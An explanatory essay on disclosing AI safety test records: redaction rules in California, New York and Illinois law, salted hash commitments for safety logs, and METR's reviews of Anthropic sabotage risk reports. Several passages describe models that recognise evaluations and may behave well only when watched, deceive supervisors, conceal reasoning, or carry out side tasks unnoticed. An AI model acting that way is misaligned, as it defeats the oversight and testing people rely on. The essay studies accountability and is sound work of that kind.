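The R-7 test consists of questions about failed laboratory procedures. One question might be why a virus won't grow, and the graders' answer would explain how to fix the problem. If the organisms were dangerous, 120 such questions with answers would amount to a troubleshooting manual for weapon makers. A test of hacking ability could be just as harmful if it included working attack code for an unfixed flaw. Publishing either test in an append-only log would be irreversible.

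The strength of this reason depends on what the questions contain. Questions about routine laboratory work covered in any textbook would give an attacker very little. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's law on advanced AI models, similarly excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk the risk from information that a model outputs if the public can already get much the same information from another source. That exclusion doesn't apply to redactions, but a reviewer could use the same test to decide whether a question is too dangerous to publish.

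Most facts about a test are safe to publish even when its questions are dangerous. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed *STREAM*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. It asks developers to report details such as how many questions a test has, how they graded the answers and how well human experts did, none of which requires publishing a dangerous question. In the R-7 entry, the developer could remove the attached questions and keep the statement that two biologists graded each of 120 answers. Adding the experts' score would also help, because a score of 64 is more worrying if experts average 40 than if they average 90.

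Criminals can try a model on public sale for themselves, so a developer would have only a weak argument for hiding its score on the grounds that criminals could use the score to choose a model. Hiding the score would also stop outsiders from checking whether the developer had applied the right rule.

### Trade secrets

Under US law, almost any information can be a trade secret if the company keeps it secret and the secrecy makes it commercially valuable (Hattingh 2025, *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*). Hattingh, a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, lists training data, system prompts, research ideas and knowledge of what doesn't work as possible examples. Even the fact that a company is pursuing a particular capability might qualify.

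R-7's existence could therefore be a trade secret while the developer is testing it, but not once it is on sale. The threshold of 60 is not a secret if the developer has published it in its safety framework. The dissent might embarrass the developer, but it would be of little use to a competitor.

The test method is a harder case. Hattingh imagines a new, very efficient safety test that a competitor could reproduce from its basic idea alone. The developer could then lawfully remove the whole procedure from its public documents, and readers could not judge the result.

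The public would benefit if competitors copied a better safety test, which makes this secret different from a method for building a more profitable model. A developer could fairly object that companies will invest less in inventing tests if rivals can use them for free. But developers would still have a reason to invent them, because they need good tests to apply their own frameworks.

Companies also have an incentive to claim too much information as trade secrets. Often nobody establishes whether something is a trade secret until the parties argue about it in court. Hattingh points out that until then, a company can withhold information that might qualify, even if its real motive is different.

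### Spoiled tests

If a developer publishes its test questions, they may end up in the training data for its own or another company's next model. That model could then score well by remembering the answers. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (August 2025) describes a laboratory troubleshooting test that avoids this problem by using unpublished procedures, which scientists wrote down from their own work.

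The effect of a leak depends on the kind of test. On a test of dangerous knowledge, like R-7's, memorised answers raise the score and make the model look more dangerous than it is. The developer might then add unnecessary safeguards, and the test would no longer distinguish one model from another. The error is more serious on a test of behaviour, such as whether a model deceives the people supervising it, because a model that recognises the scenario may behave well there and badly elsewhere, and so look safer than it is.

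Models already often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

This finding does not show that publishing tests caused the suspicion, because a model can identify a situation as contrived even if it has never seen that test. Researchers would need to compare published tests with similar unpublished ones to measure the effect of publication. If models recognise both equally often, keeping the questions secret won't solve the problem.

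AI developers have a good reason to withhold a test's questions and answers while the test is in use, because publishing them could spoil the test. That reason doesn't justify withholding the score or a general description of the method, since a model couldn't learn from either how to answer a particular question.

### Weaknesses in security

The R-7 entry records that one reviewer wanted to hold the model because nobody had tested its safeguards in any language but English. A person trying to get help with a weapon could read this and switch to French. The developer has some reason to withhold the reviewer's explanation, though it could still disclose that a reviewer dissented.

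Hiding it would provide little protection, however. Anyone with access to R-7 can try a request in French within minutes, much as an attacker could guess that a hashed server name was "secret". Customers and regulators would not learn that the developer had released the model without an important test. The developer could deal with both problems by testing the safeguards in other languages before release, but it has less reason to hurry if it may keep a weakness secret for as long as the weakness exists.

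Secrecy is easier to defend for the security measures that protect the model itself. A detailed account of how a company guards its unreleased model weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds) could help a thief. Outsiders can't easily discover these measures, and they don't need the details to check whether the company followed its rule for releasing R-7.

### What the state laws allow

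California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most powerful AI models. All three allow redactions, but only Illinois requires developers to show the originals to someone outside the company.

| Law | Takes effect | Outsider who must see the original | How long the developer must keep the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | None | Five years |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | None | Five years |
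| Illinois, SB 315 | Mostly 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Independent auditor | For the audit report, the life of the model plus five years |

California's law applies from 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report summarising their catastrophic risk assessments and the results.

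The law allows a developer to redact information where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must also keep the unredacted information for five years. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses nearly the same wording.

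Three of the four reasons for secrecy fit these grounds fairly well. The exception is spoiled tests, which neither law mentions. A developer that wanted to remove questions to avoid spoiling a test would have to argue that the questions were trade secrets or that publishing them would endanger the public. The public-safety argument might work for a behavioural test that regulators rely on, but it would be weaker for a routine knowledge test.

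Developers may rarely need the redaction rules to withhold test details, because model reports need only include summaries. R-7's developer could publish a paragraph about its biology test without the prompts, and it would not have to explain the omission because it would not have removed anything from the paragraph. A log with a required field for test method and prompts would be stricter, because readers would notice an empty field and could ask why.

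Neither California nor New York requires a developer to show officials the text it redacts from its public documents. California's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries of the risks from models that large developers use internally, but those summaries might not include the redacted information.

Both laws allow the state's attorney general to sue a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document. An unnecessary redaction would presumably make a document non-compliant, but the attorney general would need some reason to suspect that the redaction was unnecessary. An employee might provide that reason, because California forbids developers from punishing safety staff who report suspected violations of the law to the attorney general.

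### How New York dropped access to the originals

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the whole text and removed two provisions that would have made redactions easier to check.

The first provision, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), gave state officials access to a developer's safety protocol on request. The developer could withhold from them only what federal law required it to withhold. The second provision required the developer to record its tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years.

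The second provision would have been especially useful for a safety log because it would have ensured that detailed test records existed if a court or an auditor later needed them, though it did not require developers to publish them. The amended law requires a developer to keep what it removes from a published document, but that rule does not cover test prompts that were never in the document.

The amendment also reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. It still lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks, which could restore some access. The text does not specify whether those copies would be unredacted.

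New York is preparing to enforce the law. The state has opened registration for large developers, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### Auditors in Illinois and officials in Europe

Illinois's governor signed the third state law on 6 July, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor, a requirement absent from the California and New York laws. The audits start in 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

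The auditor must receive unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The developer pays the auditor but may not make payment depend on the findings. Neither may have a financial interest in the other.

The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explain any deviations. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy with a summary and send it to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, described the copy for officials as redacted too, so the auditor may be the only outsider who sees the full text.

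The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers that sign its safety chapter report their models' most serious risks to the European Commission's AI Office, and publish summarised versions where the public needs them to assess or reduce those risks. They can remove details from the public versions to protect their safeguards or sensitive commercial information. The AI Office, which developers do not choose, can compare the public versions with the fuller reports it receives.

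Congress could override the state rules. A bipartisan draft bill from two House members proposed blocking state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A later Senate draft also proposed overriding state laws, and letting the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. California's law already includes a provision that it does not apply where federal law overrides it.

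### A way to contest redactions

Hattingh published his criticism of draft bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois on 15 September 2025, two weeks before California's governor signed SB 53. He accepted that companies need some protection for trade secrets, but objected that the drafts always put that protection ahead of the public's interest in understanding catastrophic risks.

The drafts required companies to justify their redactions but set no standard for a sufficient justification. All except California's let officials request the original document, but none required officials to request it or specified what they could do after reading it. The Illinois and Michigan drafts required auditors. Hattingh doubted that a private auditor, chosen by the developer and with many other duties, would have the interest or expertise to settle disputes over trade secrets.

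His first proposal was a public-interest exception. A company could not use trade secrecy to withhold information that the public needs in order to be reasonably informed about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. It could still withhold dangerous information on grounds of public safety or national security.

Hattingh's second proposal was a procedure for contesting redactions:

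1. The developer sends its redactions and reasons to the attorney general.
2. The attorney general checks them against the legal standard.
3. If the attorney general objects, the developer can defend the redaction or suggest another way to inform the public.
4. The developer publishes the revised document.

Suppose R-7's developer had redacted its whole test method as a trade secret. The attorney general might object that nobody could tell what a score of 64 meant. The developer could then offer to publish the number of questions, the grading method and the experts' average score, while keeping the questions hidden so that competitors would not get the test. The public would still learn most of what it needed.

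Hattingh argued that the exception would not be a heavy burden. The developer would decide for itself whether the exception applied unless an official challenged a redaction, and it would have to disclose a secret only if it could find no other way to inform the public. There is also precedent in US rules on hazardous chemicals, which let the government challenge a company's claim of secrecy and let the public petition for a challenge.

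California and New York adopted neither proposal. Both laws require developers to justify redactions and keep the original, but neither sets a standard for the justification or a procedure for contesting a redaction. New York also dropped the official access offered in its draft. Illinois did more by giving its auditors the unredacted documents. This should make blatant abuse riskier, but Hattingh's doubts about whether auditors can judge trade secrets still apply.

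These choices could be hard to reverse because US law treats trade secrets as property. The Constitution's Takings Clause limits the government's power to take private property without compensation, and a law that forces a company to publish a secret can destroy its value. Hattingh expects a challenge under that clause to depend largely on whether the company reasonably expected the information to stay secret.

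In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court considered a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency publish data about pesticides. The agency could not publish data Monsanto had submitted under an earlier promise of secrecy, but it could publish data submitted later without one. In 2002 a federal appeals court went further, finding that Philip Morris could reasonably expect its cigarette ingredients to stay secret even without an explicit promise, because American law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep them secret.

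Hattingh wanted the exception in the first AI laws so that developers would not form a similar expectation. If a state later required them to publish their test methods in a safety log, they could argue they had relied on the existing redaction rules. The state might avoid this problem by making the log voluntary and offering something in return, such as protection from certain lawsuits. Hattingh notes that a recently proposed federal AI liability law took this approach. To qualify for its protection, a developer would have to make a public disclosure and could redact trade secrets only if they were unrelated to the product's safety.

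## Hash-only entries

A developer that considers a safety record too hazardous or too valuable to publish can log a hash of it instead. Readers of the log learn nothing about the record's contents, but they can check the record against the hash if the developer later reveals it. Anthropic already does this for the software flaws it finds. The idea is older than Certificate Transparency. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for recording the work of AI agents, traces it to Haber and Stornetta, who linked hashes in a chain to show when documents existed.

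### Committing to a record

Suppose R-7's developer wants to log its decision of 9 October without showing any of it. It would take these steps:

1. Staff write the record in a fixed format.
2. A computer generates a salt of 128 random bits, or 16 bytes.
3. The computer joins the salt to the record and hashes the result: C = H(salt ‖ record).
4. The developer submits C to the log, which adds it as an entry and publishes a new signed root.
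5. The developer stores the record and the salt, and keeps both secret.
6. To open the entry, the developer releases the record and the salt. Anyone can hash them together, compare the result with C, and use an inclusion proof to check that C was in the log in October.

C is a commitment, like those Eskandarian and colleagues proposed for domain names. It is hiding as long as the salt stays secret. It is binding because a cheating developer would need two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, and finding such a pair would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts.

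The salt must have a fixed length. Otherwise a developer could log the record "Do not release" and later claim that the words "Do not" were the end of the salt, which would leave "release" as the record. The joined text would be the same in both cases, so the hash would be too.

The format matters too, because "64" and "64.0" have different hashes. According to slides the IETF (2026) posted for a July meeting, seven independent groups tested whether their logging software worked together. One group learned "the hard way" that it had to hash an identifier's raw bytes, not the letters and digits that represent them. A developer should therefore keep the exact file it hashed, or it may be unable to open its own entry a few years later.

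### Guessing what R-7's entry contains

Suppose the developer left out the salt, and someone knew everything in the record except the score, the decision and the approver. There are 101 possible scores and three possible decisions. If 20 people could have approved the release, that makes 101 × 3 × 20 = 6,060 possible records. A computer that calculates 10 million hashes a second would try them all in less than a thousandth of a second and find the one that matches C.

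Most outsiders could not do this, because the record includes the text of 120 secret questions and they would need that text to build a candidate. The questions would in effect serve as the salt. But an employee who left for a competitor might remember the questions or have a copy. If the questions leaked, anyone could guess at every old entry whose record included them.

A 128-bit salt raises the number of candidates from 6,060 to about 2 × 10⁴², too many to guess even for someone who has the questions. The developer can then retire the test and publish it without exposing its old scores.

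Anyone who holds both the record and the salt can open the entry, even without the developer's permission. A whistleblower who copied both could prove that a leaked record was the one the developer had logged, and a thief could prove the same to a buyer.

### Opening one field at a time

If the developer hashes the whole record as one text, it can't reveal the decision without also handing over the 120 questions. It can avoid this by building a small hash tree inside the entry. The date can stay readable, since the log shows roughly when the entry arrived anyway. The other eight fields each get their own salt and their own hash:

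```
                      root
              /                 \
          1234                   5678
        /      \               /      \
      12        34           56        78
     /  \      /  \         /  \      /  \
    1    2    3    4       5    6    7    8
```

Fields 1 to 8 are, in order, the model identifier, framework rule, test name, test method and prompts, score, decision, approver and dissent. Hash 6, for example, is H(salt₆ ‖ "Decision: release with safeguards"). The input includes the field's name so that the developer can't later present one field's value as another's. Hash 56 is the hash of hashes 5 and 6 joined, and so on up to the root, the only part the developer logs.

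To open the decision, the developer reveals its text, salt₆, and the hashes 5, 78 and 1234. A reader computes hash 6 from the text and salt, combines it with 5 to get 56, that with 78 to get 5678, and that with 1234 to get the root. The test method lies beneath 1234, so the reader confirms the decision without seeing any of the questions.

To check whether the developer followed its own rule, a reader needs fields 2, 5 and 6. The developer can open them by revealing their text, their three salts, and hashes 1, 34 and 78. The salts and hashes total 144 bytes. The reader then learns that the rule required safeguards at scores of 60 or above, that the model scored 64, and that the developer released it with safeguards.

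Each field needs a different salt because opening one field exposes the hash of its neighbour. The reader who receives the decision also receives hash 5, which covers the score. If both fields used the same salt, the reader could hash each of the 101 possible scores with it and find that the score is 64. Bowen's 2017 requirements for hiding domain names ruled out reusing a salt for the same reason.

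Some designs for logging AI agents already allow partial disclosure. *Mandato* (2026) commits to sensitive values so that a company can disclose them later without keeping large amounts of personal data in the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts the details of each event and lets the operator disclose events one at a time. In a safety log, partial disclosure would also let a developer be selective. For example, R-7's developer could disclose the score and the decision but never the dissent, so someone else should decide which fields it has to disclose.

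### How SCITT handles confidential records

The IETF now has a general standard, Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT), for logs of signed statements. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) extends the CT model from certificates to any statement about a product, such as a security test result or a software release approval. A company signs the statement and submits it to a log. The log checks the signature, checks the statement against its own admission rules, then adds the statement and returns a receipt.

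If a statement is too large or too sensitive to send, the company can sign and submit a hash of it. The IETF slides describe a companion standard from July 2026 that sets a format for this. The format lets a reader check the company's signature without the original, and the company can choose whether to say where the original is.

The IETF dropped redaction from its certificate standard but reasonably allows hidden contents in logs of software suppliers' statements. A software buyer can get the full statement from the supplier and use the receipt to check that the supplier logged it. A domain owner who found a redacted certificate could get the hidden name only from the CA. Members of the public reading an AI safety log would be in much the same position as the domain owner.

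The passage on sensitive statements in the SCITT standard does not mention a salt. Hashing without a salt is fine for a long file that nobody could guess, but not for a short record with only a few possible values. Two individual proposals for applying SCITT to AI, neither adopted by the IETF, have this weakness.

*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes logging each request that an AI system receives and whether the system refused it, so that outsiders can check a company's claims about its safeguards. Every entry must include a hash of the user's prompt, with no salt specified, and the company must not store the prompt itself. The company therefore can't reveal the prompt later, but anyone with a list of likely prompts can hash them and compare the results with the entry. In the proposal's sample entry, the visible part of the prompt hash matches the SHA-256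 hash of "Hello World!", and the hash that stands for the user matches that of an empty string.

Those values are only placeholders, and Kamimura acknowledges the danger of guessing. The suggested defences include restricting who can search the log and how often, which would not work for a public log that anyone can download. Leaving out the salt lets users check whether the company logged their own prompts, but the company could allow the same check by giving each user the salt for that user's prompt, without helping anyone else guess it.

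The other proposal, *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), covers actions by AI agents, such as payments and credit decisions. When a company removes a sensitive field from a record, it leaves a "redaction receipt" with the field's name, a hash of the original value, the policy behind the removal, and the time of removal. Readers can see that something was removed and under which policy. But the hash again has no salt. If the hidden value were a ten-digit phone number, a computer making 10 million guesses a second would find it within 17 minutes. Emirdag requires logs to restrict access, so the design may suit a private archive, but it would be unsafe in a public one.

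A public safety log could still use SCITT's signatures and receipts. The developer would only have to put a salt in each record before hashing it.

### What an entry proves

A hash in a log can support what *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) calls an "existence and integrity proof". Such a proof shows that a text existed by a particular date and has not changed since. If R-7 contributed to a disaster in 2028, the developer could not then lower the score it had recorded in October 2026.

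The date is only as reliable as the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* points out that readers must still trust a company that keeps its own log. If R-7's developer ran the log and no outsider had saved a signed root in October, the developer could build a new log in 2028 with false dates. The log therefore needs an independent operator, or outside readers who regularly save its roots.

Until the developer opens the entry, readers see only C, 32 bytes that look random. They can't tell whether it is the hash of a safety record or of unrelated data.

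Opening the entry doesn't show that the record is true. Birkholz and colleagues say that registering a statement proves only that the issuer produced it. If R-7 scored 64 and an employee wrote 54, the commitment to 54 is still valid. Opening the entry also doesn't show that the developer logged everything. *Agent Flight Recorder* excludes completeness from its goals because it can protect only the events that reach it. The mathematics also doesn't force a developer to open an entry.

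A developer could also commit to contradictory records. It could log a separate hash for each of the 6,060 combinations of score, decision and approver, then later open whichever one suited it. The hashes would take up less than 200 kilobytes. If readers had no way to connect the other 6,059 entries to R-7, the opened one would look just like an honest record.

### Rules that would make the entries more useful

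A log could reject entries unless certain fields are readable. SCITT already requires every statement to name its issuer and subject, so that readers can find everything a company has logged about a product. If each entry also had to show the model build, the test and the type of event, readers would notice 6,060 results for one test of build 318. They might also question two results, although the second could be an honest correction.

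The developer could get around this rule by spreading the false entries over invented builds or tests. Readable names could also reveal a product the developer hasn't announced. It could use code names until release, as long as it was then required to reveal which product each one referred to.

Sequence numbers make it harder to remove records. Under Emirdag's proposal, the records for each agent count up from zero, and the log rejects any record that leaves a gap. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) also numbers each user's records, so that the user can notice missing ones when retrieving them. If R-7's developer numbered its safety records, it couldn't quietly discard number 14. But it could still choose not to write a record, which would leave no gap in the numbers.

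Kamimura's proposal also requires an entry before the outcome is known. The company logs each request when it arrives, and must later log exactly one outcome for it: a refusal, a generated answer or an error. Auditors can check that the number of requests matches the number of outcomes. In a safety log, the developer would log each test when it began and again when it had the result. If it ran the biology test five times and reported only the lowest score, the log would show four tests without results.

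As Kamimura concedes, this can't catch a company that never logs the request. It would work better for safety tests, because outsiders may know that a test has to happen. If the developer's framework requires a biology test before every release, and R-7 goes on sale without a log entry for the start of that test, the omission is obvious. Extra, unreported runs of the test would remain hard to detect.

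Another rule could require developers to open entries on demand. It would have to specify who can ask, how soon the developer must respond, and which fields it must open. The demand should cover every entry about a model, not just the disputed one, so that contradictory versions are revealed together. This is probably the most important of the rules, because without it a developer can keep unfavourable records closed. Its weakness is that it depends on the developer, just as recourse for a redacted certificate depended on the CA, and a bankrupt company may have nobody left to open its entries.

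The developer could also say that it had lost the salt. Without those 16 bytes, even an honest developer with a perfect copy of the record can't prove that it matches the hash. Because the excuse is hard to disprove, the rule should penalise the loss whatever its cause. It could treat an entry that the developer can't open as a record of a broken safety rule. Any fine would have to be larger than the secret is worth to the developer. New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation might be too small to stop a large developer from hiding evidence that it released a dangerous model. An honest developer could protect itself by leaving a copy of its salts with an auditor.

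A zero-knowledge proof lets a reader verify that a statement about a secret is true without learning anything else about the secret. R-7's developer could use one to prove that the hidden decision follows from the hidden score under rule 5, without disclosing either. This would be most useful before release, when the score may still be a trade secret. After release, opening the two fields would be simpler.

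The proof would apply to whatever the developer wrote down, so it would work just as well for a false score of 54. *NovaFabric* mentions a method for proving a model's test results without revealing its weights, which ties the score to an actual model instead of to an employee's report. The method works only if the whole test is a calculation. R-7's biology test isn't one, because two biologists grade the answers, and a proof could not show that they had graded fairly.

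R-7's developer should also have to commit to the model before seeing the audit questions. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), which discusses how to certify private AI models, describes a procedure in which a company sees the audit data before it commits to a model. The company could then prepare a model specially for the audit.

### What volume and timing reveal

A log can leak information even if nobody can read the entries. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, want future standards to allow entries that contain only a hash of an agent's conversation. They warn that such an entry still reveals that an interaction took place, and when. Emirdag notes that timestamps and sequence numbers show how active an agent is, and recommends restricting access to them as strictly as to the records themselves, which a public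 log can't do.

In an online discussion in 2026, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler considered how an AI company could prove, after an incident, that it had published the true and complete record of what its agent had seen and done. One way would be to publish hashes of all its agents' activity in near real time. A record that matched an earlier hash would be more credible, though sceptics might still accuse the company of "patiently seeding a false trajectory". The discussion is on a page of short posts named after an unrelated question, *Has anyone done a breakdown of the various state-level AI bills*.

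Adler stopped short of recommending this, partly because the hashes might reveal more than the company intended. The number of hashes would show how much AI labour the company used and how fast that was growing. If the number dropped at night and at weekends, competitors could estimate how much the agents still depended on human staff. Adler also suspected there would be leaks nobody had thought of.

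One commenter suggested hiding the real number by mixing in hashes of random text. Another idea was to publish a single commitment every 50 milliseconds, whether or not anything had happened. Each commitment would cover the company's entire private log at that moment without revealing its size. After an incident, the company could disclose the relevant entries, with a zero-knowledge proof that they came from the log and that the company had only ever added to it. As evidence that this would work, the commenter cited an answer from ChatGPT. Adler agreed that somebody could probably design a suitable system.

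A fixed schedule solves the problem Adler raised, because the number and timing of the commitments no longer depend on the company's activity. At 50-millisecond intervals, the company would publish about 1.7 million commitments a day. A safety log would need far fewer, since a developer makes release decisions much less often than its agents act. Competitors could still infer from a cluster of entries that a launch was close, but publishing one commitment a week would prevent this. The schedule would also make the date of each record less precise. If R-7's developer committed every Friday, nobody could tell whether it had written the record before or after a release that Wednesday.

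Hiding the number of entries also makes cheating easier. If each week's log shows only one hash, readers can't notice 6,060 versions of the R-7 record, or a test without a result. Random decoys cause the same problem, because a developer could dismiss any awkward entry as a decoy.

A safety log could avoid this by giving each weekly commitment a fixed number of slots, say 64, and having the developer fill the unused ones with salted commitments to the word "empty". Every inclusion proof would then contain six hashes, however many real entries there were that week. A year later, the developer would have to open all the empty slots. Readers could then count the real entries, when the count would no longer reveal a launch.

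## Redacted summaries checked by an outside reader

A developer can publish its safety record immediately with the sensitive parts removed, instead of logging only a hash, and let one outsider read the full version. The outsider then tells the public whether the developer had good reasons for the cuts and whether the missing text changes the conclusion.

R-7's developer might publish every field except the 120 test questions, which it would replace with a note saying it had removed them for public safety. A biologist would read the complete entry and publish a short statement, which might confirm that the questions contain dangerous laboratory advice, that they are hard enough for a score of 64 to be meaningful, and that the developer has cut nothing else. Readers would learn far more than they could from a hash, but they would have to trust the biologist.

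The log can at least show which text the biologist read. The developer publishes a salted hash of the removed field next to the readable fields and gives the biologist the text and the salt. If the text and salt produce the published hash, the biologist's statement applies to exactly what the developer logged. If the developer publishes the questions years later, anyone can judge whether the biologist described them fairly.

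No safety log works this way yet. But METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has done the biologist's job for several of Anthropic's reports.

### The pilot of 2025

On 20 August 2025 Anthropic gave a small team at METR a complete draft report, along with the cuts it proposed to make. The report argued that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, were very unlikely to take harmful actions of their own that would contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic asked for public comment on both the argument and the cuts, and specified four criteria for judging the cuts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gave these answers:

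| Criterion | What the reviewer judges | METR's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of information is missing, and how much | Fairly small cuts about training methods, data filtering, differences between models and internal research |
| Justification | Whether the stated reasons are right | Yes: the cuts prevented misuse or protected commercially sensitive details |
| Balance | Whether the cuts weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in transparency | Yes: publishing the details would have helped the public little or even reduced safety |
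| Materiality | Whether the cuts bear on the reviewer's disagreements with the report | Only the cuts about differences between models mattered to METR's assessment |

METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut where it occurred. Readers could not have checked this themselves, because an unmarked cut leaves no trace in the public text.

One of METR's requests led Anthropic to publish more. Anthropic had removed its explanation of how it knew that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, nor Opus 4.1 than Opus 4. METR relied on this explanation and asked for a summary of it. In the final report, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power, and added some details about how the two Opus models differed. Anthropic kept the estimate itself secret,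 which METR thought appropriate, although METR could not directly verify the estimate.

This episode shows a gap in the materiality criterion, which covers only cuts that bear on a disagreement. Here the hidden information gave METR a reason to agree with Anthropic, and METR reported it anyway. Suppose R-7's developer hid the human experts' average score on the biology test. A reviewer who saw that the experts averaged 90 might agree that a score of 64 was tolerable. The reviewer would have no disagreement to report, but the public could not see why the reviewer was satisfied. A better test is whether someone with only the public fields could reach the same conclusion.

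### Five missing passages

On 11 February 2026 Anthropic gave METR the full text of a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) reports five missing passages, each marked with a footnote. Anthropic had removed four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety.

METR largely accepted these reasons but commented on two of the labels. One of the four passages labeled intellectual property contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. The passage labeled public safety also concerned operational security, and METR thought the label should include that. The difference between intellectual property and other commercially sensitive information could matter legally, because California lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents it requires, but not everything they want to keep from competitors.

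METR found that, on balance, publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic and would not much improve the public's understanding of the risk. It added that Anthropic could release some of the information in one passage with little downside, but did not say which passage. The hidden text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

METR sent Anthropic a draft of this review on 25 February, and Anthropic produced a revised report on 3 March. METR's second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the revised report, dropped two significant criticisms, six minor ones and one point that private correspondence had already settled. Its findings on redaction stayed the same. METR still counted five missing passages and thought Anthropic could publish part of one. Anthropic had improved its arguments in response to criticism but had apparently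 not released the extra information.

METR (2026) published both reviews and recommended the first to readers because it covers the report as METR originally received it. METR expected the public report to resemble the March version in content, though not necessarily in wording, so readers could not be certain they had the text METR had reviewed. If Anthropic had logged a hash of each version, METR could have given the hash of the one it reviewed.

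### Evidence that was never in the report

The four criteria apply to passages that a company writes and then removes. A company can also keep information from the public by never putting it in the report, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic's omissions were appropriate.

Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen of METR's questions about the Opus 4.6 report. It told METR that its scan for training tasks that might reward seeking power had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. It also said that a test of whether the model could carry out side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, so the published result was probably too high. METR published both facts in its review.

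The pilot had produced a more serious example. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Such pressure can teach a model to conceal its reasons. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR could not have caught this by comparing the full text with the public version, because Anthropic itself had not known about it.

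In its third exercise, METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The section had no redactions for METR to comment on, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that it relied heavily on unpublished evidence. This evidence included internal tests and a survey of 16 employees on whether Opus 4.6 could, with modest improvements to its tools, replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it could.

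Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and a summary of its follow-up conversations. It had contacted five employees to clarify their original answers, which implied more risk, and one of them never directly answered the question. The accurate result was that 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one gave no clear answer. "Below 50%" was the lowest answer on the form, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have counted as evidence of safety.

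METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have rejected the section's conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. But it relied on other evidence to agree that the risk was very low, such as its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. A reader who judged the three documents by their redactions would have thought this one was the most open.

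A summary in free prose has no required fields, so readers can't spot an omission by seeing an empty one. Its reviewer should therefore also list the unpublished evidence the conclusion depends on.

Neither required fields nor a reviewer would reliably reveal a danger that the developer has overlooked. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes one that Anthropic disclosed in August. For eleven months, the filters that stop its models from helping to make biological weapons had not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to the models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic had not considered these platforms in its February Risk Report, and has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low. METR had not reviewed that report's sections on biological weapons. Even if it had,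 it would presumably have learned no more about the platforms from the full text than from the public version.

### Who chooses the reviewer, and what it may publish

Anthropic chose METR and set the terms. METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to their models. This arrangement leaves less room for financial pressure than the Illinois law, under which the developer pays its auditor. Still, an organisation that hopes to test a developer's next model early has some reason to stay on good terms with that developer. METR has also evaluated models without the developer's involvement, including two from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so its work does not depend entirely on invitations.

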